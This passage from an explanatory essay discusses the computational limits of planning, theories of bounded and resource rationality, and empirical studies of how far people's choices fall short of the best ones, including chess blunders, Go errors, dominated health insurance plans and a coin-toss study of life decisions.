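Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning under these conditions is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

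Even if Alice would settle for a life that is nearly the best, there may be no fast method guaranteed to find one. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that, for several kinds of problem with hidden information, polynomial-time methods either can't guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best one or are unlikely to. For example, such a method can't, or probably can't, guarantee her at least half the value of the best policy on every problem of these kinds.

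Alice might instead consider only policies simple enough to write down, such as always saving a tenth of her income. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this probably makes the problem easier, but still far too hard for any known fast method. Even evaluating one such policy is hard, because she would have to add up its results over all the ways chance events could turn out. So a rule of thumb might bring someone close to their best life, but they would usually have no way to calculate that it does.

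The strongest result of this kind is about plans of unlimited length. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that it is undecidable whether a planning problem has any plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, even with unlimited time.

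Even small planning problems can be undecidable. The planning result rests on an older theorem about simple machines that move between states at random, and Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, proves that theorem for a machine with only seven states. In planning terms, a person must choose her whole sequence of actions before seeing any results. Each action changes the probabilities of the seven states, and she wants to know whether any sequence raises the probability of one particular state above 1/7.

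The proof builds a word puzzle into this question. The player gets pairs of strings, such as (a, ab) and (ba, a), and has to arrange them, with repeats allowed, so that the first strings joined together match the second strings joined together. Here the first pair followed by the second works, since both joined strings are "aba". If a set of pairs has no solution, a player who tries longer and longer arrangements will never learn that she should stop. Rote encodes the strings in the probabilities, so that a sequence of actions passes the threshold exactly when it solves the puzzle.

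This theorem doesn't apply to Alice's life, because her life will end. With a latest possible date and finite lists of actions and observations, a computer could in principle try every policy. But the theorem does show that a problem's difficulty doesn't depend only on its size. No algorithm can solve every such problem with seven states, although a phone can find a route through a road network with ten million intersections.

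All these results concern the hardest problems of a given kind, and nobody has shown that an ordinary life is one of them. It helps that people can reverse many of their choices and often find out early that something is going badly. Still, if the standard conjectures of complexity theory are right, neither people nor machines have a fast method that finds the best policy in every case when information is limited. A machine advising Alice therefore couldn't count on computing her best life and then checking how far her choices depart from it.

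### Planning in large steps

People do make plans that cover years, and Russell explains how with the example of a PhD. The degree takes about a trillion muscle commands, but nobody plans it at that level. A student plans to choose an adviser, get funding, get a visa, go to Berkeley, do research and write a thesis. When the visa becomes urgent, she breaks that step down into choosing a visa type, collecting documents and applying. She can put "go to Berkeley" into the plan without choosing a flight, as long as she is sure she can get there without spending so much time or money that it ruins the rest of the plan.

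Game programs don't plan like this. Russell writes that AlphaGo considers only single moves, and that its successor AlphaZero looks perhaps fifty steps ahead. Fifty rounds of muscle commands would cover about five seconds of a person's life.

Planning in a hierarchy can save a great deal of work. Sixty-four yes-or-no choices can combine in about 1.8 × 10^19 ways. A planner who groups them into eight blocks of eight and finds the best combination within each block has to examine only 8 × 256 = 2,048. She loses nothing if the blocks are independent, and little if they affect one another only slightly. Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which Russell cites on the importance of hierarchy, that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts.

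When the blocks do interact, planning them separately can miss the best plan. Suppose the commuter divides her journey into getting to the station and getting from there to the platform. One road reaches the north entrance in 10 minutes, and another reaches the south entrance in 12. If she plans the first part separately, she takes the road to the north entrance. But the platform is 8 minutes' walk from the north entrance and 1 minute from the south, so her journey takes 18 minutes when it could have taken 13, even though she took the fastest road to the station and the fastest walk from the entrance she reached.

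A hierarchy also hides options. While Russell types a sentence, he can choose how to finish it, but it doesn't occur to him to abandon it and take an online rap course. He grants that some of the options he never considers might be better. (An observer who wants to learn from such behaviour has to work out which step of which plan the person is on.) People can miss more important options too. Russell says that people rely on a vast stock of actions at many levels, and someone whose stock doesn't include "get a PhD" can't plan to get one. If nobody in Alice's family went to university, she may choose sensibly between the library and the mine without ever considering the life she would have liked most.

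Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility theory one of its standard foundations. Savage recognised that his theory, taken literally, requires a person to choose a single policy for the rest of her life, complete in every detail. He thought this requirement was ridiculous and proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", which are simplified versions of the full problem. Each state in a small world combines many states of the real one, and each outcome, such as "librarian", stands for an uncertain future that the person has decided not to examine further.

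An expected utility calculation in a small world can be done without error and still give the wrong answer. The commuter who counts only minutes takes the motorway, even when she has a train to catch and the back road is the better choice. To know whether she can safely leave the train out, she has to look at the larger problem that the small world was meant to let her avoid. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and considered it a matter of judgement and experience.

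Small worlds also make it harder for an observer to infer what people want. A commuter who forgot about her train and took the motorway chose the best option in the problem she had in mind. An observer who knows about the train and assumes she remembered it might conclude that she doesn't much care about catching it.

### Distance from the best life

Russell concludes that people are further from being rational than a slug is from overtaking a starship. This comparison measures how much of the search people can complete, not how much satisfaction they miss. For example, two people might each have 10^(6 trillion) possible lives. The first would be almost equally happy in any life with good health, a few friends and tolerable work. The second wants only to prove one particular theorem, and almost none of her possible lives include the proof. Neither can search all her options, but the first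 will probably miss very little satisfaction as a result, while the second will probably miss nearly all of it.

A person can find an option that ranks near the top even when the number of options is very large. Suppose she could sample 300 of her possible lives at random and keep the best. The chance that it would be among the top 1 percent of all her possible lives is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, whether there are a trillion of them or 10^(6 trillion).

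Nobody can sample lives, and a high rank among possible lives may not be worth much. Most random sequences of muscle commands would produce convulsions and then an early death, so a life in the top 1 percent could still be dreadful. Almost everyone alive has a far better life than nearly all the sequences in Russell's count would produce. A person's life can rank above almost all of her possible lives and still leave her much less satisfied than the best one would.

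Russell's calculation supports the claim that nobody can find the best life by brute force, and the complexity results make a general shortcut unlikely. His further claim that people often act against their own preferences needs evidence about actual choices. To measure how far people's choices fall short of the best one, researchers have to use problems small enough that they can work out the best choice and compare it with what people do.

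## What rationality means for a limited mind

Even in a small problem, finding the best choice takes time and effort. Someone who stops thinking before she has found it may be making a mistake, or she may have better uses for the time. According to *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), people disappoint psychologists, who see them make irrational errors, but inspire computer scientists, who admire how many kinds of problem people can solve. The paper attributes both reactions to people's limited computing power, which forces them to take shortcuts that sometimes fail but has also made them good at using the power they have.

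To tell a sensible shortcut from a mistake, we need a standard of rationality that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. The four main proposals are satisficing, rational metareasoning, bounded optimality and resource rationality.

### Settling for good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant about his situation, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. He proposed that people satisfice instead. A satisficer has an aspiration level, the lowest value she counts as satisfactory. She considers options one at a time and stops at the first that reaches this level. For example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer of at least that much.

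Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. One of his answers was that she may have to accept or refuse each offer before she sees the next. She then needs a threshold, and the question is how high to set it. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs her *c* dollars. The best threshold *x* is the price at which one more offer would bring an expected improvement of exactly *c*:

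(20,000 − *x*)² / 20,000 = *c*.

If waiting costs $1,250, she should accept anything above $15,000. If it costs only $50, she should hold out for $19,000.

A satisficer doesn't have to do this calculation. In Simon's account, her aspiration level rises when she finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she doesn't. This rule is easy to follow, but her level may settle too high or too low. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), add that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but that such work didn't consider other designs for the decision maker.

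Simon also argued that a good decision strategy has to suit both the mind that uses it and the environment it works in. According to Lieder and Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), this idea inspired the theory of ecological rationality, developed by Gerd Gigerenzer and others. The theory holds that simple rules can ignore most of the available information and still work well, because they exploit regularities in the environment. For example, a threshold of $15,000 works well in a market where waiting is expensive but poorly where new buyers call every day.

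### Deciding whether to think

Rational metareasoning applies expected utility to thinking itself. The agent chooses the computation *c* that maximises

max over *a* of E_c[ U | *a* ] − cost(*c*),

where E_c[ U | *a* ] is her estimate of the expected utility of action *a* after she has done the computation. She doesn't know in advance what the computation will reveal, so she has to average over its possible results.

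Suppose Alice is choosing a phone contract. Contract A has a flat rate and is worth 5 to her. Contract B charges by the call and is worth either 7 or 1, depending on how her usual calls add up. She has all of last year's bills, so she could work it out, but until she does the sums she considers both values equally likely. B then has an expected value of 4, so if she chooses without thinking she takes A and gets 5. If she does the sums, half the time she finds that B is worth 7 and takes it, and half the time she finds that it is worth 1 and takes A. Her expected result is

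0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.

Doing the sums gains her 1 on average, so she should do them only if the effort takes away less than 1. They are valuable because they might change her choice. If B were worth either 4.5 or 3.5, she would take A whatever she found, so the sums would gain her nothing even if they took no effort.

But Alice has just done a calculation to find out whether to do a calculation. If that also takes effort, she first has to decide whether it is worth the effort, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing which computations to do is often harder than the original problem. In chess, a player with two minutes left would like to examine only the lines of play that lead her to the best move, but she can't tell which they are without examining them.

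### Choosing a program

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by judging the program that an agent runs, where metareasoning judges each decision about what to compute. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M if it is

*l** = argmax V(*l*, M, E), over all programs *l* that M can run,

where V(*l*, M, E) is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine M in the set of environments E. Perfect rationality also maximises expected utility, but over every possible way of responding to events, including ways that no program could carry out in time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves and lose on time. Of all the programs that fit into the computer's memory, at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal even if it often plays the wrong move.

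Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simple machines, such as one that reads addresses and sorts letters. This machine has several procedures for reading an address, each with a quality *q* and a running time *t*. If every second reduces the value of the result by *c*, the best program is the single procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*. Alice's choice has the same form. Taking A immediately has a quality of 5 and needs no time. Doing the sums has a quality of 6, so it is better only if the time it takes reduces the value by less than 1.

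Running two procedures in sequence can be better than running either alone when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. A rough procedure takes 1 second and has a quality of 0.4, and a careful one takes 6 seconds and has a quality of 0.8. The careful procedure alone finishes in time with probability 0.4, so its expected quality is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The rough one alone has an expected quality of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Running the rough one and then the careful one gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. People who form a quick impression before they study a problem may be doing something similar.

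An agent with a bounded-optimal program doesn't have to decide how long to think, because a designer has already worked that out. The program may contain only a crude rule about when to stop thinking, as long as no other program that the machine can run does better overall. Metareasoning and bounded optimality can therefore lead to different judgments of a single decision. Suppose Alice always takes the flat rate, and one day she does so when a minute of arithmetic would have saved her a lot of money. Her choice is an error by the standard of metareasoning, but not by that of bounded optimality if her rule belongs to the best program that her brain can run.

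People have no designer, so the reply to the regress works for them only if evolution and learning have found good programs. That is an empirical assumption, and it might hold for catching a ball but fail for choosing a pension.

Resource rationality makes this assumption in order to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths take bounded optimality as a standard for human minds and combine it with what psychologists know about the limits of those minds. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives their formula for the best heuristic, or mental shortcut, which in slightly simplified form is

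*h** = argmax { E[ u(result) ] − E[ cost(*t*_h, ρ) ] }, over all heuristics *h* that the person's brain can carry out.

Here u(result) is how much the person values the result, and the cost is the value of whatever else she could have done with the time *t*_h and the mental resources ρ. A psychologist who uses this method works out the best heuristic for a task, then checks whether people behave as if they were using it.

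*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) presents bounded rationality as optimality under constraints and uses this idea to describe reasoning in language models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for decisions in which the agent also chooses how much mental effort to use.

### What a choice reveals

Suppose the sums would cost Alice 2, so she skips them and takes contract A, and B turns out to be worth 7. She has made a mistake and lost 2 by the standard of perfect rationality, but she has chosen correctly by the standard of metareasoning. If she faces many choices like this one, B will be better about half the time, so always taking A will lose her 1 on average, while doing the sums every time would lose her 2.

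An observer who doesn't know what B is worth to Alice will draw different conclusions depending on how he models her. If he assumes that she is perfectly rational, he concludes that B is worth 1, because she would otherwise have taken it. If he knows that she skips the sums, he learns nothing from her choice about whether B is worth 7 or 1. If he thinks there is an even chance that she did them, he should expect her to take A with probability 1 if B is worth 1, and with probability 0.5 if B is worth 7. The probability that B is worth 1 is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds.

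If Alice takes B instead, the observer learns much more. She would never take B without doing the sums, so she must have done them and found that it was worth 7. An unusual choice can therefore be better evidence than a default one, at least if the observer can rule out carelessness. The default choice shows only that Alice, before thinking about it, expected B to be worth less than A.

The time Alice takes also matters, since an immediate answer suggests that she did not do the calculations. Some algorithms try to infer from a person's choices how much computing she has done. Watching Alice for longer may not help, as with the driver who always overestimates the time on the motorway. If she never looks at her bills, the observer learns no more about contract B from ten renewals of contract A than from one.

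Alice's case supports Russell's claim that people act against their own preferences, since she would rather have B. It also shows that they can do so without reasoning badly. A machine that can add up her bills effortlessly should do so and tell her about B, but it will have no reason to if it has already concluded from her choice that she prefers the flat rate. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* reports that recent AI alignment proposals have taken up resource rationality because people have limited cognitive abilities and may not even have rational preferences.

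*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) argues that resource rationality can also help engineers predict what people will do in new situations. A designer who knows someone's limits can calculate the best strategy within those limits for a task that nobody has yet watched her do. This works only if people's strategies are close to the best ones.

### How well people ration thought

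*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) made people's planning observable by having them plan with mouse clicks. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web for three steps and gained or lost 5 or 10 points at each stop. They could see the number at a stop only by clicking on it before they set off, and each click made them wait three seconds. The researchers calculated the best strategy for choosing where to click and when to stop clicking. The 95 participants in the first experiment earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have earned by clicking at random.

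Participants also changed their strategy to suit the task. They tended to compare the first stops on each path when only those could have a large gain or loss, and to follow a path to its end when only the last stop could. But they had a strong habit of planning forwards. In one version where they could click anywhere and every stop had the same range of values, 92.4 percent of their clicks continued outwards from the start or from a stop they had already revealed, compared with 75.5 percent under the best strategy. The habit reduced their performance very little, because planning strictly forwards works nearly as well as the best strategy in that task.

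These results come from favourable conditions that someone choosing a career doesn't have. The screen displayed everything participants had found out, so they hardly needed to remember anything, and they got immediate feedback over many rounds.

A person can also save effort by simplifying the problem before she plans. Savage left the choice of a "small world" to judgement, but Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose a formula for it. Their participants moved a dot through mazes with seven obstacles. A mental map *c* includes some of the obstacles and ignores the rest, and its value is

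VOR(*c*) = U(π_c) − |*c*|,

where π_c is the best plan according to the map, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real maze, and |*c*| is the number of obstacles on the map. Every step costs 1, so an obstacle belongs on the map only if ignoring it would cost more than one extra step.

In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula includes. Another experiment used obstacles that lay far from the best path but mattered for choosing it. After each maze, the 78 participants saw two possible obstacles and had to say which one had been there. The formula predicted which obstacles they would remember. To check that planning caused this, Ho and colleagues had 88 other people look at the same patterns without planning and 80 follow a trail marking another participant's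 route. After the researchers accounted for these two groups' answers, the formula still helped to explain what the planners remembered.

The evidence from Ho and colleagues supports the claim that people mostly notice the obstacles that the best map would include, which is weaker than their conclusion that people balance simplicity and usefulness optimally. To find the best map, the researchers' program tried every combination of obstacles, 128 for each maze, and solved the maze for each one. This is far more work than solving the full maze once, so people can't be saving effort that way. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good maps. Until someone explains this, the regress remains a problem for resource rationality as an account of what happens in people's heads.

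Practice changes how people plan. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4 by 9 board. They built a model of a player who searches ahead from the current position and sometimes overlooks things, and fitted it to each participant's moves. Over five sessions, 30 participants improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to planning further ahead and 46 to overlooking less. The participants had not become better at judging positions. Planning depth also increased with experience among 1,000 people who played the game on their phones.

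In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The players planned further ahead when they had more time, as resource rationality predicts, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they overlooked more at the longest time limit, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. The extra thinking was therefore a poor use of time, unless the players had no other use for it. Online chess players behave more as resource rationality predicts. They think longer in positions where thinking helps more, and strong players do this more than weak ones.

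Because practice changes a person's limits, an observer can't measure them once and then rely on the result.

### Simple rules and convenient costs

Gigerenzer distinguishes risk, where the decision maker knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where she doesn't. He argues that under uncertainty a simple rule can do better than an attempt to optimise, even if thinking takes no time or effort. He therefore rejects the idea that optimising is the ideal and that people use simple rules only when they are unable to optimise.

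His favourite example is investment. The standard method estimates each asset's future returns from past data and calculates the best portfolio. The simple rule divides the money equally. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the equal split with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of financial data, and none of the 14 was consistently better. They estimated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets. With less data, it puts too much money into assets that happened to do well in the past, an error the equal split avoids because it doesn't use past data.

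Defenders of resource rationality can accept all of this. Their formula selects the heuristic that works best in the person's actual environment, so if the equal split works best there, it is resource-rational. The investor's mistake was to treat rough estimates as exact. But this reply doesn't help someone who has to choose a rule now, because to apply the formula she would have to know how each rule performs in her environment, and under uncertainty she doesn't. The experiments with the spider can't settle the disagreement, because the researchers told participants how likely each gain and loss was.

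Another objection is that anyone can make a choice look optimal by assuming the right costs. If Alice ignores sums that would gain her 1, a researcher can assume that doing them would cost her more than 1. If she ignores sums that would gain her 100, the researcher can assume a cost above 100. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that researchers sometimes move from using resource rationality as a method for building models to claiming that people really are resource-rational. For example, people give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states. A researcher can describe this as an optimal choice based on distorted probabilities, whether or not people actually choose that way. Rahnev would accept conclusions about human rationality only from models that researchers specify completely in advance, and he finds very few of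 these.

The charge is much weaker if the same cost has to explain many choices. Suppose Alice skips an hour of arithmetic that would gain her 1, and the next day, just as busy and just as tired, does an hour of equally dull arithmetic that will gain her 0.5. No single cost for an hour of arithmetic explains both decisions. Callaway and colleagues fitted their model to some of each person's rounds and tested it on the others, and Ho and colleagues registered their predictions before they collected the data, so both models could have failed. But these researchers could control the task and count clicks or obstacles. An observer who sees only that Alice chose contract A cannot check the costs he assumes in these ways.

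Some errors are hard to explain as ways of saving time or effort. People sometimes hold a cherished belief more strongly after they see evidence against it, as members of a doomsday cult did in the 1950s when the world did not end on the predicted date. Someone short of time might ignore the evidence or adjust her belief too little, but it is much less clear why saving effort would make her adjust it in the wrong direction.

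In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) accepts resource rationality as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think. One reason for doubt is that whether a choice counts as rational depends on which limits we treat as fixed. Alice was right to skip the sums if we count only what she could do in her head, but she may have been wrong if she had a calculator in her drawer.

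## How far measured choices fall short

Whether Alice was right to skip the sums depends on which of her limits we accept, but the price she paid for skipping them does not. The expected value that a person loses by following her own policy instead of the best one is her regret:

regret = V^π*(*s*₀) − V^π(*s*₀),

where π is her policy and π* is the best one. To measure regret, a researcher has to know what the person wants and which policy would get her the most of it. Researchers rarely know both, so they use more indirect measures. They check whether a person's choices contradict one another, compare her moves in a game with those of a perfect or stronger player, look for cases where she pays more than she needs to, or ask how happy a decision has made her.

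### Choices that contradict one another

Economists can test whether someone is maximising anything without knowing what she wants. They treat each purchase as evidence of how she ranks her options, a method called revealed preference. If Alice buys one basket of fruit when she could have afforded another, she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, she must like the first more, because she could have bought the second and some extra fruit.

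Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and Alice buys 2 apples and 4 pears for $10. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 apples and 2 pears for $12. The second basket would have cost only $9 in the first week, so she seems to prefer the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only $8 in the second week, so she also seems to prefer the second basket. If more fruit is always better for her, no utility function fits both purchases. If she had bought the two baskets in the opposite order, she would have had the same fruit for $17 instead of $22.

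The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions like this, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's purchases obey the axiom, some well-behaved utility function explains them all. But a single slip is enough to break the axiom, so he later proposed an index of how badly someone breaks it. The index multiplies every budget by the same number *e*, between 0 and 1, and counts basket *i* as revealed preferred to basket *j* only if

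*e* × (cost of *i*) ≥ cost of *j*, both at the prices when she bought *i*.

The person's score is the highest *e* at which her contradictions disappear. If Alice's budgets shrink by just over 10 percent, she has less than $9 in the first week and can no longer afford the second basket. Her first purchase then doesn't show that she preferred the first basket, so nothing contradicts the second purchase, and her score is 0.9.

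In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, at an exchange rate that varied by round. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. Participants received €0.25 for each point that counted in one randomly chosen round.

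The average score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. About 23 percent of the real participants never contradicted themselves, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to consistent. People over 65 scored about 5 percentage points lower than those under 35, and people with low incomes scored about 3 points lower than those with high incomes.

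Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth when the person who handled their finances scored one standard deviation higher. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for past income, education, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. But it comes from only about 500 households, and something they didn't measure could still make people both consistent and rich.

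A person can be consistent and still choose badly. Suppose that in one round a participant can have 50 points in the blue account, 100 in the red, or a mixture. If she puts everything in blue, she has an even chance of 50 points instead of an even chance of 100. Someone who does this in every round, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect score for consistency, because her choices fit a utility function that counts only blue points. Twenty-nine of the participants almost always put everything in the same account. The commuter who overestimates the time on the motorway every morning could also get a perfect score.

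The two accounts differ only in colour, so to catch such cases Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of each choice, with blue and red exchanged, and tested all 50 choices together. The average score fell to 0.733. This fall somewhat overstates the problem, because adding choices can lower a score but never raise it. Still, if someone cares only about her winnings, her choices should be consistent with their mirror images.

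A high score may also fail to carry over to other decisions. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China make 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment. They compared the customers' scores with scores calculated from two years of their meat and vegetable purchases, and found no correlation. Among 302 other customers, scores were moderately correlated across three experimental tasks, which involved risk, food and sharing money. Supermarket choices were more random than experimental ones, and they varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. These results make it harder to read the Dutch scores as a measure of general decision-making ability. The scores may partly reflect a narrower skill with numbers and risk, which would also help people build wealth.

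### Games with a known answer

Consistency tests don't assume that people have a particular goal, but chess players almost always want to win. Researchers can therefore look for mistakes in single moves, provided they know which moves are good. They know this for positions with up to six pieces, because computers have solved all of them by working backwards from the end of the game. The resulting table, called a tablebase, lists the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly.

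Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a chess tablebase to find blunders, which they define as moves that give up a certain win or a certain draw. They examined 24.6 million moves by amateurs playing online and 880,000 from international tournaments. They excluded positions that were already lost, because no move there could make the outcome worse.

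They call the share of legal moves that are blunders the position's blunder potential, β. It is also the chance that someone who moved at random would blunder. Real players did much better than that, and their blunder rates roughly followed the formula

β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

The formula gives the blunder rate we would see if players were *c* times as likely to pick a given sound move as a given blunder. The best fit for *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6 percent for amateurs and 1 percent for tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38 percent and 8 percent.

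Anderson and colleagues then tested how well difficulty, skill and time predict blunders. They trained a program to identify the blunders among 600,000 amateur moves, half of which were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The program was right 53 percent of the time when given only the time the player had left, 55 percent when given only the two players' ratings, and 75 percent when given only the difficulty of the position. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy.

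This is surprising, since a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. Part of the explanation may be that a small advantage on each move adds up over a whole game. Skill also mattered more when the researchers compared players in the same position, where ratings alone predicted blunders with 62 percent accuracy. But players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in very dangerous positions than weak amateurs did in fairly safe ones. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain this as a deliberate strategy.

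Players also blundered more often on moves they had spent longer thinking about, even in the same position. They presumably thought for longer when they didn't know what to do. An observer therefore can't assume that a slow choice is reliable.

A tablebase is a harsh standard. The amateurs had three minutes each for a whole game, so even a player with the best program a human brain could run would blunder. Tablebase ratings also don't account for the opponent. Two moves that lead to a draw with perfect play get the same rating, even if one of them sets a trap that most people would fall into.

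Nobody has solved full games of chess or Go, so researchers judge moves in these games with programs that play better than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) scores professional Go players' moves using the program KataGo, which estimates the chance of winning after its top-rated move and after the player's move. The score is 100 percent minus the difference. If KataGo's move would give a 62 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 59, the score is 97. The missing 3 points are the player's regret for that move if KataGo's estimates are right. The estimates may be wrong, because a program can rate one move above another when both would lead to the same result.

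In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used the Go program KataGo to study professional games played between 1980 and 2026. They measured how strongly the unsettled fights on different parts of the board depended on one another. In games that were still evenly balanced, the professionals' error rate rose steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulated, while the error rates of Go programs seemed to stay low throughout. This fits the idea that connections between choices make a problem hard, although professionals may also be tired or short of time by that stage. KataGo may also miss some of the other programs' errors because it is a Go program itself.

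Cerioli and colleagues found that the connections between fights in professional Go games began to increase after 2008 and rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. If players have started to take on harder problems, a count of errors can mislead, because a professional who makes more mistakes than her predecessors did may still be a better player.

### Paying more for the same insurance

Outside games, researchers seldom know the best choice, but they can sometimes show that a person's choice was worse than another available option. An option is dominated if another is at least as good whatever happens, and better in some cases. Health insurance provides examples, because employers often offer plans that differ only in price and in the deductible, the amount a patient pays for care each year before the insurance starts to pay.

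Suppose Alice can have a health insurance plan with a $500 deductible for $2,000 a year, or an otherwise identical plan with a $1,000 deductible for $1,300. The first plan's premium is $700 higher, and its lower deductible can save her at most $500, so it costs her at least $200 more however much care she needs. An observer can tell that it is a bad deal without knowing how healthy she expects to be or how much she dislikes risk.

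Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, studied employees who chose from a menu that included dominated plans. Most of the employees would have been better off if the firm had put them all in the plan with the best average value. People made similar choices in follow-up experiments with much simpler menus, so the long menu was not the main problem. Bhargava and colleagues attribute the choices to a poor understanding of insurance and to naive ideas about risk and price. For example, people may take a low deductible as a sign of a good plan without comparing it with the extra premium.

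The simpler menus also help test the defence that people were saving effort. Alice can compare two plans in a few minutes, so avoiding the comparison would be worth $200 to her only if she found thinking very unpleasant. But the choices in the follow-up experiments were hypothetical, so participants had less reason to think hard than someone choosing a real plan.

Employees at many other firms can make the same mistake. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) estimate that a high-deductible plan financially dominates a low-deductible one at about half of the firms they examined. Employees could typically expect to save more than $500 a year by choosing the high deductible, often without any added financial risk. Liu and Sydnor suggest that this can happen without anyone intending it. If employees in the low-deductible plan cost more on average, perhaps because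 sicker people choose it, an employer who passes the difference on can raise that plan's price by more than the lower deductible could save.

Some people may have reasons for their choice that the arithmetic doesn't include. Someone with no savings might prefer a higher premium, deducted from her pay in small amounts, to a sudden bill for $1,000. That would explain why she avoids the cheaper plan, but the same explanation is much less plausible for a well-paid colleague with savings.

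People who make this mistake may also make other financial mistakes. Some American employers match what employees save for retirement, up to a limit, and many employees save too little to receive the full match. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines records from 2014 to 2017 for employees of a large public university and treats this failure and the choice of dominated health plans as linked. Both decisions involve money and employee benefits, so a link between them is weaker evidence of a general weakness in decision-making than a link between less similar decisions, such as choosing a health plan and choosing a spouse.

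### Decisions that change a life

No one can list everything that might follow from a marriage or a new career, so a researcher can't look for dominated options in those choices. Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, instead invited people who couldn't make up their minds to toss a virtual coin on his website. Their questions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour, according to *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

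*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) reports on people who tossed a coin to help them decide whether to make a change in their lives. Those who made a change were substantially happier some months later than those who did not. This comparison proves little by itself, because someone may leave her job because a better one is waiting. The coin toss helps because its result doesn't depend on a person's prospects. For important decisions, people whose coin favored change were more likely to make one than people whose coin favored staying put. They were also happier six months later and more satisfied with their decision.

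Many participants ignored the coin, so the difference between the two groups understates what a change did for those who obeyed it. Suppose 55 of every 100 people whose coin favoured change made one, and 45 of every 100 whose coin favoured staying did so anyway. The coin then altered the decisions of 10 people in 100. If the first group is 0.1 points happier on average on a ten-point scale, and the coin affected happiness only through these decisions, the change was worth

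0.1 / (0.55 − 0.45) = 1 point

to each of the people who made it because of the coin. The calculation is very sensitive to small errors, since any bias in the difference between the groups also grows tenfold.

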